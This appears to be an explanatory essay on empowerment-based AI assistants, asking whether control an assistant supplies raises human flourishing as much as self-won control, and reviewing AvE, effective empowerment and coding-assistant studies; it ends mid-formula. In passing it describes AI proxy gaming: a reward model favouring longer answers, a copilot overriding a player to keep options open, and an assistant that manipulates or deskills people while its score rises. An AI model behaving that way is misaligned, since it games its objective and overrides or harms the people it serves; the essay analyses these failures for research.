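# Self-won and AI-granted control: does an assistant that raises human empowerment also raise flourishing?

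## What it means for an assistant to raise a person's control

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how far a person's actions can determine what happens next. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have proposed AI assistants that raise a person's empowerment instead of working out what the person wants and pursuing it. The idea is attractive partly because people with more control over their lives tend to live better. But many of those people gained control through their own skill and effort or through lasting resources, whereas an assistant would supply it ready-made. It is not obvious that control supplied this way does the same good for a person's flourishing, which means how well their life goes, including well-being, health and the exercise of abilities.

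### Measuring control in bits

The measure comes from work on simulated organisms. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity behind the various things that living creatures seek. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account have little in common physically, but more of any of them gives the organism more options. The simplest way to score options, counting the available actions, fails because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

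Their solution borrows from the theory of communication. Treat the person's action as a signal that someone sends and the later state of the world as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most that the later state could reveal about the action:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the action (or a sequence of actions), S is the state that follows, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the actions. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S. It equals H(S) − H(S | A), the uncertainty about what will happen minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In the 2005 definition, S is what the agent's own sensors register, but work on assistants mostly uses the state of the world.

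In the simplest case, a person faces k doors, each of which always leads to a different room. Knowing the door removes all doubt about the room, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest, at log2 k, when the person is equally likely to pick any door. Empowerment is therefore 0 bits with one door, 1 with two and 3 with eight. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that in any world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Chance lowers empowerment. If each of two doors opens onto the wrong room one time in ten, the person has about 0.53 bits instead of 1, and if this happens half the time, the person has none.

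Extra actions don't add control either, unless their effects differ. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all do the same thing, so its empowerment is zero. If one of those actions had a different effect, the agent would have two distinct choices and one bit of empowerment. Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what someone could do, whether or not they ever do it. Salge and colleagues open with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open.

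The formula has no term for what the person wants. A choice among 1,024 colours of wallpaper counts as ten bits, while a choice between staying at home and going out counts as one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can choose an interface that gives broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal, rather than one that lets the person attain any goal they might hold. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore score power by the goals a person could attain. The two measures agree when a person can attain each of k goals for sure, since both then give log2 k bits. They differ over long menus, because an assistant that maximizes channel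 capacity would offer as many options as it could, with no allowance for people who choose badly from a long list.

### Why build an assistant around it

An assistant that pursues a person's goals must first know what they are, and it usually infers them from behaviour. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes raising the person's control over the environment instead, because inference struggles when there are many possible goals or when nobody can list the candidates. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people act against their own aims, do not always know them, and change them, and that an assistant that optimizes a slightly wrong version of those aims can do real harm. Clearing a box out of a corridor, by contrast, increases the person's control and helps them whichever room they are heading for.

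The 2024 paper compares such an assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter and does not prescribe the best outcome. It also proves that a version of empowerment with a long enough horizon gives a lower bound on people's average reward, if their possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and every state can eventually be reached. Those are strong assumptions, and "reward" here means success at whatever goal a person has, which is much narrower than flourishing.

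*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach beyond toy worlds to language models that help people write code.

### Goodhart's law

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, which is in turn a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. In an assistant, empowerment is a proxy for the good of the person it helps.

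The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control events, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail: regressional, where selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise; extremal, where very high values of the proxy occur in conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds; causal, where the intervention itself breaks the relationship; and adversarial, where another party with different goals breaks it.

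The causal form of Goodhart's law threatens an empowering assistant most directly. Scott Garrabrant defines it in *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: when a proxy and a goal correlate but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, "intervening on the proxy may fail to intervene on the goal". The goal may instead cause the proxy, or a third factor may cause both.

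In an example from the explainer *What is Goodhart's law?*, a coach puts players on stilts because taller people are better at basketball. The players are now taller but don't play any better. Recruiting people who are already tall avoids this problem, because their height comes with whatever usually accompanies it. The problem arises when someone raises the proxy, in this case height, in a new way.

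The stilts are a good parallel. Height does help a basketball player directly, as MIRI notes in its announcement, so the coach has some reason to want it. But stilts don't give a player the long arms or the years of moving at that size that come with being tall. A proxy that has a real effect on the goal when people acquire it in the ordinary way can lose much of that effect when somebody adds it artificially.

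Software can make the same error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a scoring model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. A language model trained against those scores then writes longer answers that are no better. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton used a simple environment to test whether standard reinforcement learning algorithms would pursue something that only correlates with their objective. One type of algorithm did and another did not.

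An assistant could give a person control without the skill, effort and lasting resources that usually come with it. How much this control would improve the person's life depends on how much of the usual benefit comes from control itself and how much from the skill, effort and resources.

### Three questions inside the word "granted"

Self-won control comes from a person's own skill, effort and lasting resources. Granted control comes from an assistant or some other party. The word "granted" conflates three separate questions: who produced the control, whether it would last without the assistant, and whether somebody can withdraw it.

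*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains empowerment with two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The one with the key has more empowerment, even if it never leaves. If an assistant permanently gives the other occupant a key, that person can choose to stay or leave, which is one bit of control. The assistant granted this control, but the person keeps it even if the assistant breaks down.

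An assistant could also keep the key and open the door whenever the person asks. The person can stay or go, so they again have one bit of control, but they lose it if the assistant breaks down. The control they would have left is their unaided control. A person's dependence is the difference between their control with the assistant and their unaided control, which is zero bits if they hold the key and one bit if they have to ask. Heitzig and Potham use a similar pair of quantities in one of their models, where a person has power y while a robot is active and a smaller power x when it is not.

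The basic formula gives one bit in both cases because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, it treats the assistant's behaviour as part of the environment through which the person acts. In this calculation, a reliable doorman is equivalent to an unlocked door.

Revocability, the possibility that whoever supplies control can withdraw it, is separate from dependence. A borrowed key works without the assistant's help, but the lender can ask for it back. If an assistant has instead irreversibly committed to opening the door on request, nobody can cancel the service at will, but the person still depends on the assistant and would lose the service in a power cut. Heitzig and Potham prove that their power-maximizing robot would often make such commitments if it could, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

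Self-won control can also depend on someone else. A programmer may spend years mastering rented software, and the vendor can still end the licence.

These distinctions matter because the possible reasons for worry apply to different cases. If control does people good only when they have earned it, then even a key they are given to keep falls short. If the danger is that skills fade or help stops, a key to keep is fine, but relying on a doorman to open the door is a problem. If living at someone else's discretion is harmful, a borrowed key is worse than one given to keep, however well it works.

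### When good things arrive regardless

An assistant might also open the door at eight every morning, take the person to the park and bring them home, whatever the person says or does. This person gets out more than someone who has a key but prefers to stay in. But the person has zero bits of control over these events, because nothing they do changes what happens.

The trip to the park is a granted outcome. It lacks contingency, the relation in which a person's action makes an outcome more or less likely. With granted control, the person's choice still decides what happens, even if the assistant does all the work.

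Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction when they study people who share a space with somebody else's assistant. In their example, a bystander can take several actions, but once the assistant has learned its job, they all lead to the same future. They point out that a place can stay accessible entirely because of other agents or outside forces. A measure based only on which states remain reachable would then show no loss, even though the bystander's empowerment falls.

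A person can also have control without a good outcome. Someone who can choose among eight unpleasant rooms has three bits of control, but every option is bad. Studies of assistants need to distinguish the two, because a person who is better off after receiving help may have gained from what was delivered, from having a say in it, or from both. Most real help combines them. For example, Ellis and colleagues trained their coding assistant to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make, so the programmer is given some of the code but still determines what the program becomes.

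The hard case is when the person's choice does determine the outcome, but only while the assistant keeps working. Suppose an assistant raises someone's empowerment by a certain number of bits, all of which would vanish if it stopped. How much does that person's flourishing increase, as a share of the increase that the same number of self-won bits would have brought?

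## Why control and flourishing go together, and what changes when control is supplied

Nobody appears to have measured that share directly. The usual reason to expect a large one is that people with more control over their lives tend to be healthier and happier. How strongly this supports the expectation depends on why control goes together with health and happiness.

### People with more control

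In 1998 the psychologists Margie Lachman and Suzanne Weaver compared people's sense of control with their health and well-being in three national samples of American adults aged 25 to 75. In every income group, people who felt more in control were healthier, more satisfied with their lives and less depressed. People on low incomes felt less in control on average, but those who did feel in control had about the same health and well-being as people with higher incomes.

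Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported in 1997 on 10,308 civil servants in London, followed for about five years. The odds of a new coronary event, such as angina, were 1.93 times as high for staff who had little say over their work at two assessments three years apart as for staff who had a lot of say both times. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for employment grade, negative mood and the usual risk factors for heart disease. It also appeared when personnel managers rated the jobs, so gloomy workers' descriptions of their own jobs can't fully explain it.

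Correlations like these could arise even if control did people no good. Money buys options, and it also buys better housing and medical care. Some people may have little control because they are already ill. Cheerful people may rate both their control and their lives more highly than others in the same circumstances. Questionnaires also record how much control people believe they have, whereas empowerment measures how many outcomes they could actually bring about.

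Researchers can deal with some of this by measuring income, starting with healthy people and asking managers as well as workers. But better measurement would not change the fact that almost everyone in these studies had control because of their skills, position or savings, and so had those things as well as control. None of them got it from an AI assistant. The civil servants come closest to an exception, since an employer decides how much say each job carries, but people mostly get the jobs with more say through qualifications and promotion.

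### How the link could break

Suppose control and flourishing are correlated, and a developer builds an assistant that increases people's control in order to raise their flourishing. Control is then a proxy for flourishing, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal failures of a proxy into three kinds, according to where someone intervenes.

Someone may change a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. In their example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, which help pupils on two tests whose scores used to go together. Once all the pupils have these skills, they no longer explain why some do well on both tests, so the scores track each other less closely, though pupils may still do better on both. An assistant that taught people useful skills would likewise make control a poorer guide to who was flourishing, but people could still be better off.

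Sometimes the goal causes the proxy through an intermediate step, and someone changes that step. Good health, for instance, gives people the energy to run their own affairs. If an assistant runs an exhausted person's affairs on their instructions, that person may have as much control as a healthy one and still be exhausted.

Someone may also set the proxy directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. For example, a teacher can change pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

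The closest match to an empowering assistant is the normal cobra effect, a variant of metric manipulation that the paper lists among adversarial failures. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In this kind of failure, a regulator rewards an agent for raising some measure, and the agent raises it by changing a cause that nobody had observed or that had always been constant. Here the developer is the regulator, the assistant is the agent, and the constant cause is the assistant's own help, which was zero for everyone in the earlier studies. This can happen without any hostile intent if the assistant is good at raising the measure its developer chose.

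In the paper's diagrams of these failures, no arrow runs from the proxy to the goal, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. Control probably does contribute directly to flourishing, as height does to skill in basketball. Supplying control is therefore more likely to raise flourishing by less than the correlation suggests than to have no effect.

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim distinguishes misunderstanding causal relationships from acting in a way that changes them. As an example of the second failure, people who exterminate birds to protect their crops may find that the birds were also eating other pests. Manheim considers this failure harder to avoid and expects it to appear when AI systems are fully deployed, because test environments are usually too simple to reveal it. An assistant could fail in both ways if its developer wrongly assumes that all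 control does the same good and its help erodes the skills that made people with control flourish.

### Two routes to the same total

An assistant told to raise a person's control can teach them, give them something to keep, or do the work for them. Philosophers of science call this kind of intervention ambiguous because it specifies a total but not how to reach it.

The standard example of the problem is a hypothetical one about cholesterol, from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend lowering it. But total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it. A person with a medium total can have high LDL and low HDL, or the reverse. In the example's invented figures, the chance of heart disease is 80% in the first case and 10% in the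 second.

The rate across the whole population is about 48%, so the advice to aim for a medium total could do great harm or great good. Observing people who already have a medium total doesn't help much either. About 61% of them have heart disease, because high LDL is the more common route to a medium total, but neither intervention would produce that figure. Even a randomized trial could mislead, because it would give an accurate result for the drug tested without showing that another drug might have the same effect on total cholesterol and a very different effect on the heart.

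Spirtes and Scheines then change the example so that only the total affects the heart. Every way of reaching a medium total now gives the same 30% risk, so the ambiguity no longer matters.

The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, raised the same problem about real studies of obesity and mortality. These studies rely on body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. Different ways of changing a person's index may have different effects on lifespan, even if they all result in the same index. Hernán and Taubman concluded that the causal question in such studies is not well defined, because the researchers don't specify which interventions they are comparing.

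The computer scientist Judea Pearl disagreed, arguing in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that the effect of a condition is distinct from the effect of whatever caused it. A government may be able to ban cigarette advertising but not smoking, yet researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, and can use that knowledge to judge many policies. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas inside, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the ride. The method used to change a condition may have side effects, which Pearl would count separately.

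Pearl's defence applies if people respond to control as a car responds to tyre pressure, which has the same effect however it came about. But Pearl also accepts that body mass index is a crude measure, and that a proper description of obesity would list several factors. He defends the effect of the whole list. If people respond differently to control that comes from their own skill and control that comes from an assistant, a proper description of control needs at least two factors. Each factor has a definite effect, but the effect of changing their total is undefined until someone specifies which factor changes.

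Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Aggregation* that, at least where effects are linear, the sum has a definite effect only if each part's effect on the outcome is proportional to its weight in the total. This condition is demanding. In their example, treating time spent in education as a single cause of wages assumes that extra time in kindergarten raises future wages as much as extra time in high school.

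They also simulate what happens when the condition fails. A total might have two equally weighted parts, where one unit of the first raises the outcome by 1 and one unit of the second raises it by 2. A common statistical method treats an outside influence on the total as a natural experiment, and if that influence moves both parts equally, the estimated effect is 1.5 per unit of the total. But if a policy raises the first part by two units and lowers the second by one, the total rises by one unit and the outcome doesn't change. An assistant that supplied a lot of control while the person's own skills declined would be this kind of policy.

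### A model with two kinds of control

A small model makes the argument easier to follow. Its numbers are all invented to show how the parts fit together.

Let B be a person's self-won base, meaning the control they have through skill and lasting resources, and let G be the control that an assistant grants. Their total control is

C = B + G

and their flourishing is

F = bC + (1 − b)B

The number b, between 0 and 1, is the share of the benefit that comes from having control, whatever its source. The remaining share, 1 − b, comes from the base, for instance from using one's abilities or knowing that one's resources will last. Substituting the first equation into the second gives F = B + bG, so a unit of self-won control adds 1 to F and a unit of granted control adds b.

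Before the assistant exists, G is zero for everyone, so C and F both equal B, and flourishing rises one for one with control. This is true for any b from 0 to 1, so nobody could work out b, even from a survey of a million people. Adjusting for skill and resources would not help, because people with the same base would also have the same control, leaving no differences to compare.

In real populations, some people have been given control by others. Suppose these grants are unrelated to people's own bases and account for 5% of the variation in control. The slope of flourishing against control is then 1 − 0.05(1 − b). With b at 0.3, the slope is 0.965, compared with 1 if granted control were as good as self-won control. Such a small difference would be very hard to separate from the effects of income, health and mood.

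Once the assistant arrives, b begins to matter a great deal. The table shows this for one person with a starting base of 5 and b set to 0.3.

| What happens | Base B | Grant G | Control C | Flourishing F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The person builds their base by 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The assistant grants 1 and the base stays the same | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5.3 |
| The assistant grants 1 and the base erodes by 0.2 | 4.8 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
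| The assistant then stops | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The assistant grants 1 and the base erodes by 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Raising the base by 1 adds 1 to flourishing, while granting 1 unit of control adds only 0.3, although both bring control to 6. If the grant also lowers the base by e, because the person practises less or neglects other resources, the net gain is 0.3 − e.

Control, meanwhile, rises by 1 − e, so for any erosion between 0.3 and 1 the person has more control but flourishes less. In the last row of the table, control rises by 0.5 and flourishing falls by 0.2. A developer who monitored only control would think the assistant was helping.

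In this model, control supplied by an AI brings (b − e)/(1 − e) of the flourishing that the same net increase in self-won control would bring. Here e is the erosion and b is the share when there is no erosion, which is 30%. With an erosion of 0.2, a net increase in control of 0.8 raises flourishing by 0.1, compared with 0.8 if the person had won that control themselves, so the share falls to one eighth.

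After the assistant stops, the person is worse off than at the start by the erosion, e. Whether they would have been better off without the assistant depends partly on how long the help lasted. Suppose the erosion is 0.2, happens at once and is never reversed by the skill coming back. The person is then 0.1 above their starting level in each year of help and 0.2 below it in each year afterwards, so they need two years of help to make up for every year without it.

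When b is 0, flourishing depends only on the base, and granted control adds nothing to it. The assistant is then like the teacher who changes the grades, and any erosion is a loss with no gain to offset it. When b is 1, flourishing equals control. This is the condition that Tsao and colleagues identify, since B and G have equal weight in total control and would now have equal effects on flourishing. Erosion still matters in this case, because a grant of 1 brings a net gain of 1 − e while it lasts and a loss of e when it ends. Even someone who is sure that control does the same good from any source therefore needs to know how the help affects people's skills.

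Learned-helplessness experiments and studies of earned rewards bear on b, and studies of people who work with AI bear on e.

The model is crude. It is linear, but a first way out of the house is probably worth more to someone stuck indoors than a tenth is to someone who isn't. It also puts control and flourishing on a single scale. A key that the assistant gives a person to keep is hard to classify, since it belongs in B if control has to last and in G if people have to earn it. Erosion could also be negative if the assistant taught people while helping them. Their base would then increase, and they would keep that gain after the help stopped.

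### Is empowerment nearly enough?

Some people think the gap between control and a good life is small. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a safe AI does not have to learn human values in detail, because it "simply needs to empower us". He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different long-term goals require much the same means. Nearly everyone can use more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, even if their goals change.

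Cannell also uses this argument to address concerns about Goodhart's law. The further ahead one plans, the more similar the best plans for different goals become, and empowerment estimates the path they share. On this view, empowerment is about as robust as a proxy can be, because it is central to almost all reasonable goals.

The post supports this with an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which a simulated assistant tried to maximize another agent's choices without knowing what that agent wanted. The assistant opened a door for the other agent, and when it planned far enough ahead, it got out of the way so the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel because the agent would have fewer options inside.

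Cannell also suggests that curiosity, social status and even fun derive largely from empowerment. One commenter replied that this could mean either that people want fun because they have learned that it brings them control, or that evolution gave people a taste for fun because it tended to bring their ancestors control. The commenter rejected the first account, because people and animals play long before they could know that play will be useful, and accepted the second. People want to have fun and avoid suffering "as an end in itself", whatever the evolutionary reason. An AI that maximized their control would therefore pursue a different goal from theirs. For example, it would have them accumulate resources and never spend them.

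Cannell agreed that planning for the long term favours saving over spending, and proposed using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This is part of what "almost" means in the title. It is a substantial concession, because an assistant that needs to know what people enjoy to decide when they should stop accumulating options again faces much of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid.

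The commenter's objection is about things people want besides control. Even without that objection, the convergence argument does not show that b is close to 1. It shows that control is useful for reaching goals, and control is equally useful whether a person wins it or an assistant grants it. But a person's flourishing also includes using their own abilities, which an assistant cannot do for them.

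Building up the base is not always good for people either. The same commenter imagined two AIs. One spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday gives them to the person to use for life. The other spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday on the person gathers more resources without help. The first is good and the second is bad, but the commenter couldn't see how the empowerment formula would distinguish them. The model above would even score the second higher if the new ruthlessness counted as skill. A later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation, because a person's goals are unsettled and open to influence.

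Cannell predicts that a very capable AI would mostly supply control rather than try to make people more capable, because it is probably "easier for the AGI itself to do the hard work", at least until people can upload their minds to computers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever humans can.) Cannell adds in the comments that an AI more capable than humans would create wealth for a person more effectively than it could turn them into someone who creates it.

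An assistant that maximizes C values a unit of B and a unit of G equally, so it will provide whichever takes less time. Suppose it has 100 hours, and teaching a person one unit of control takes 10 hours while supplying one takes 5. It will supply 20 units, which add 6 to flourishing if b is 0.3. Teaching would have produced only 10 units of control but added 10 to flourishing. If supplying a unit took 2 hours, the assistant could supply 50 units and add 15 to flourishing, more than it could by teaching. With no erosion, supplying adds more to flourishing than teaching only if each unit takes less than 3 hours, three-tenths of the time teaching takes. If each granted unit also erodes the base by 0.2, supplying it has to take less than 1 hour.

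## How empowerment objectives count control that depends on the assistant

Whether an assistant teaches people or keeps doing things for them depends on the exact objective its developers give it. A small example helps compare the objectives researchers have proposed.

A person stands in a hallway with eight rooms, two open and six locked. Without help, the person can reach two rooms, which is 1 bit of control. An assistant that can pick locks could raise this to eight rooms, or 3 bits, by opening any door on request, giving the person keys to keep, or teaching the person to pick the locks.

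| What the assistant does | Control while it works | Control if it stops | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Opens doors on request | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Hands over keys | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Teaches lock-picking | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

An objective that counts only the control a person has while the assistant works gives all three kinds of help the same score. Adding the person's unaided control would distinguish the doorman from the keys and the lessons. The keys and the lessons would still score the same, although only the lessons leave the person with a skill. To favour self-won control, an objective would also need to include how the person gained that control.

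### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues proposed the first of these objectives in 2020 and called it Assistance via Empowerment, or AvE. Their assistant learns to maximize

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements, such as not bumping into things. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state, and c is the weight on that estimate.

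Du and colleagues introduce the idea with a hallway full of heavy objects, where they want a robot to clear a path for the person rather than pick them up and carry them through. Their formula favours clearing the path over carrying people to a place the robot has chosen. But a robot that carried people wherever they asked would give them as many destinations as a clear floor would.

The first experiment could not show this difference because the assistant had only one way to help. A simulated person stood in a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for them to move, and the assistant could push the blocks. The assistant sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. When the person was in the middle of the grid with a block on each side, they reached the goal in all 100 trials, taking an average of 4.8 steps.

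Du and colleagues compared this with an assistant that tried to work out the person's goal. When it had two candidate goals and one was right, it also succeeded every time and needed only 2.6 steps. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not among the candidates, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. The assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

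A block stays where the assistant leaves it, so the experiment's setup ensured that the person would have kept this control after the assistant had gone, regardless of the score. For a doorman, the score would depend on how the developer simulates the future. All eight rooms count if the simulated assistant keeps opening doors, but only two count if it stands still.

In the second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program also steered the craft. It received the player's last 20 commands but not the location of the flags. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues simulated 10 random flights from each position and measured how widely their end points varied.

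After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with a copilot that received this bonus and 50 with one that did not. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55). They gave higher ratings for having enough control over the lander (4.7 compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest this result was weaker because the copilot kept the craft steady but left them less command of the side thrusters.

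The variation in end points is a property of the spacecraft, and it is the same whether the player or the copilot steadied the craft. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the player's and copilot's empowerment is "coupled". Their tests with simulated players show that a player can get a good result without having control. One simulated player never touched the controls, so it had no influence on where the craft went. It never landed alone, but it landed 5.9% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 9.7% with the empowering one.

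When empowerment was given too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can go almost anywhere while it is in the air but not after it lands. The paper acknowledges that an assistant that mainly pursues empowerment can prevent landing. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' work had raised the same problem, noting that simulated flights vary less as the craft nears its goal. The copilot that helped people was also rewarded for landing, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone.

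The reviewer also asked what the approximation would do in a wheelchair. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always gets the person to the other side of the road, while going into traffic can end in many ways. The approximation scores going into traffic higher because its outcomes are more varied. Exact empowerment would avoid this error because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the person's action is known.

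The study compared two copilots but did not have people fly alone again after their 100 assisted games, so it can't show whether the better copilot improved their own flying.

### What people actually do with their options

*Empowerment*, in its original sense, is about what a person could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces this in 2024 with effective empowerment, which is about what the person does do:

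effective empowerment = E[ Σ γ^t I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

Here a_t and s_t are the person's action and the state at step t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters. The calculation uses the actual behaviour of both the person and the assistant.

Two doors that lead to different rooms always give 1 bit of ordinary empowerment, but they give 1 bit of effective empowerment only if the person uses them equally often. Someone who takes the left door nine times in ten has 0.47 bits of effective empowerment, and someone who always takes it has none, even if they prefer the room on the left. An option that a person keeps in reserve but never uses therefore adds nothing to effective empowerment. This is a problem for measuring dependence, because while the assistant works, people often don't use the skills they would fall back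 on if it stopped.

To estimate the quantity, the researchers train neural networks to tell the real future from randomly chosen ones. One network takes the person's latest action as input and another does not. If including the action makes the real future look much more likely, the action probably affected that future. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two estimates. The networks learn from episodes in which the assistant is present, so the futures they learn to predict already include its help.

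The paper's theorem connects this quantity to reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the average reward people receive, on a scale from 0 to 1. β describes how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. With β at 10 and effective empowerment at 0.25, the average reward must be at least 0.14. The theorem assumes a long horizon, evenly spread goals, reachable states, and that the odds of people choosing an action rise exponentially with its value to them.

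The proof links empowerment to reward through the person's goal. Over a very long horizon, where people end up depends on what they are trying to achieve, so an action can't carry more information about the distant future than about the goal. An action carries information about the goal only if some actions serve that goal better than others, in which case people gain reward by choosing well. High effective empowerment is therefore a sign that people can get more of what they want.

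J is the reward that people get while working with the assistant, so even if every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees nothing about how they would do without the assistant.

The experiments used only simulated people. On the easiest grid puzzle, which had two blocks, the new method and AvE did about equally well. With more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method still helped. The researchers also tested the assistants in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored about 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one and 5 with AvE. In another kitchen, the new assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

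The simulated cook was a program from earlier research that had been trained to imitate recorded play. The scores measure how well it did with a partner, and the experiment did not include teaching it to manage alone.

The paper acknowledges that empowerment can conflict with what people want. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having one for that reason. The example concerns options people give up deliberately, and it applies to lasting control as much as to borrowed control.

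Yang and colleagues compare bystanders' effective empowerment with and without the assistant. The same comparison would measure how much the person receiving help depends on the assistant, provided that the unaided measurement was taken after a period of help, so that it included any change in skill.

### Stopping where the programmer has to decide

*Empower*, the method that Ellis and colleagues developed for language models, is a much simplified version of effective empowerment. It sets γ to 0, so it considers only the person's next action. It also replaces the information that this action carries about the future with an upper limit, the action's unpredictability:

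I(next action; future) ≤ H(next action)

A predictable action carries little information. If a programmer is about to type something predictable, typing it gives them little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant may as well type it.

The training procedure takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It then finds the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop. Suppose the next three words each have a 95% chance and the fourth has a 30% chance. The probability of the first three together is 86%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 26%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The user study used a more permissive threshold of 6.25%.

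In the hallway, this assistant would take the person to the eight doors and let them choose. It wouldn't have to consider whether they could have got there alone.

A language model determines what counts as predictable, and it may be far more capable at programming than the person using it. An expert and a beginner who have written the same opening lines get the same suggestion. The expert saves some typing, but the beginner may receive a loop they could not have written, and so gain control that they would lose without the assistant. The objective does not account for this difference because it does not measure the person's ability. The training programs also came from a language model, which had attempted 4,138 competition problems.

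In simulations, Ellis and colleagues used another language model as the programmer and scored the results partly by effort. A program that failed its tests scored zero. One that passed scored

0.999^(0.1 × words read + 0.5 × words written)

where the words are really tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A programmer who writes 400 tokens without help scores 0.82. One who reads 200 tokens of suggestions and writes 100 scores 0.93. This is a sensible measure of convenience, but it treats all writing as a cost, including the writing through which a beginner would learn.

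The user study compared two assistants with the same underlying model. One used Empower, and the other had a cap on the length of its suggestions. Each of the 18 participants spent 25 minutes on a Python problem with no assistant, then 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

The results favoured Empower on most measures:

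| Measure | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |

People also rated its suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but the group was so small that this could easily have been chance. In the summary of the 2026 conference version, Ellis and colleagues suggest that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work.

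That is a plausible reading, and being left with the interesting decisions may be good for people. But preference and acceptance rates measure the experience of working with the assistant. They would look the same whether participants had learned useful techniques from it or stopped thinking about the routine parts. The unaided session came first, so it can't show how 30 minutes of help affected anyone's ability. To find out, researchers would need to give participants a new problem to solve without the assistant afterwards, and compare their results with those of a group that had practised alone for the same time.

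### Counting the goals a person can attain

In the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose, a goal g is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability to attain it from state s is

C_g(s) = 1, if s is already in g

C_g(s) = γ_h × E[C_g(s′)], if it is not

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount slightly below 1 for each step of delay. If the process ends before the person attains the goal, C is 0. Applying the second line repeatedly gives the probability that the person will attain the goal, reduced according to how long it takes.

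The person's power adds up these capabilities across all the goals they might have:

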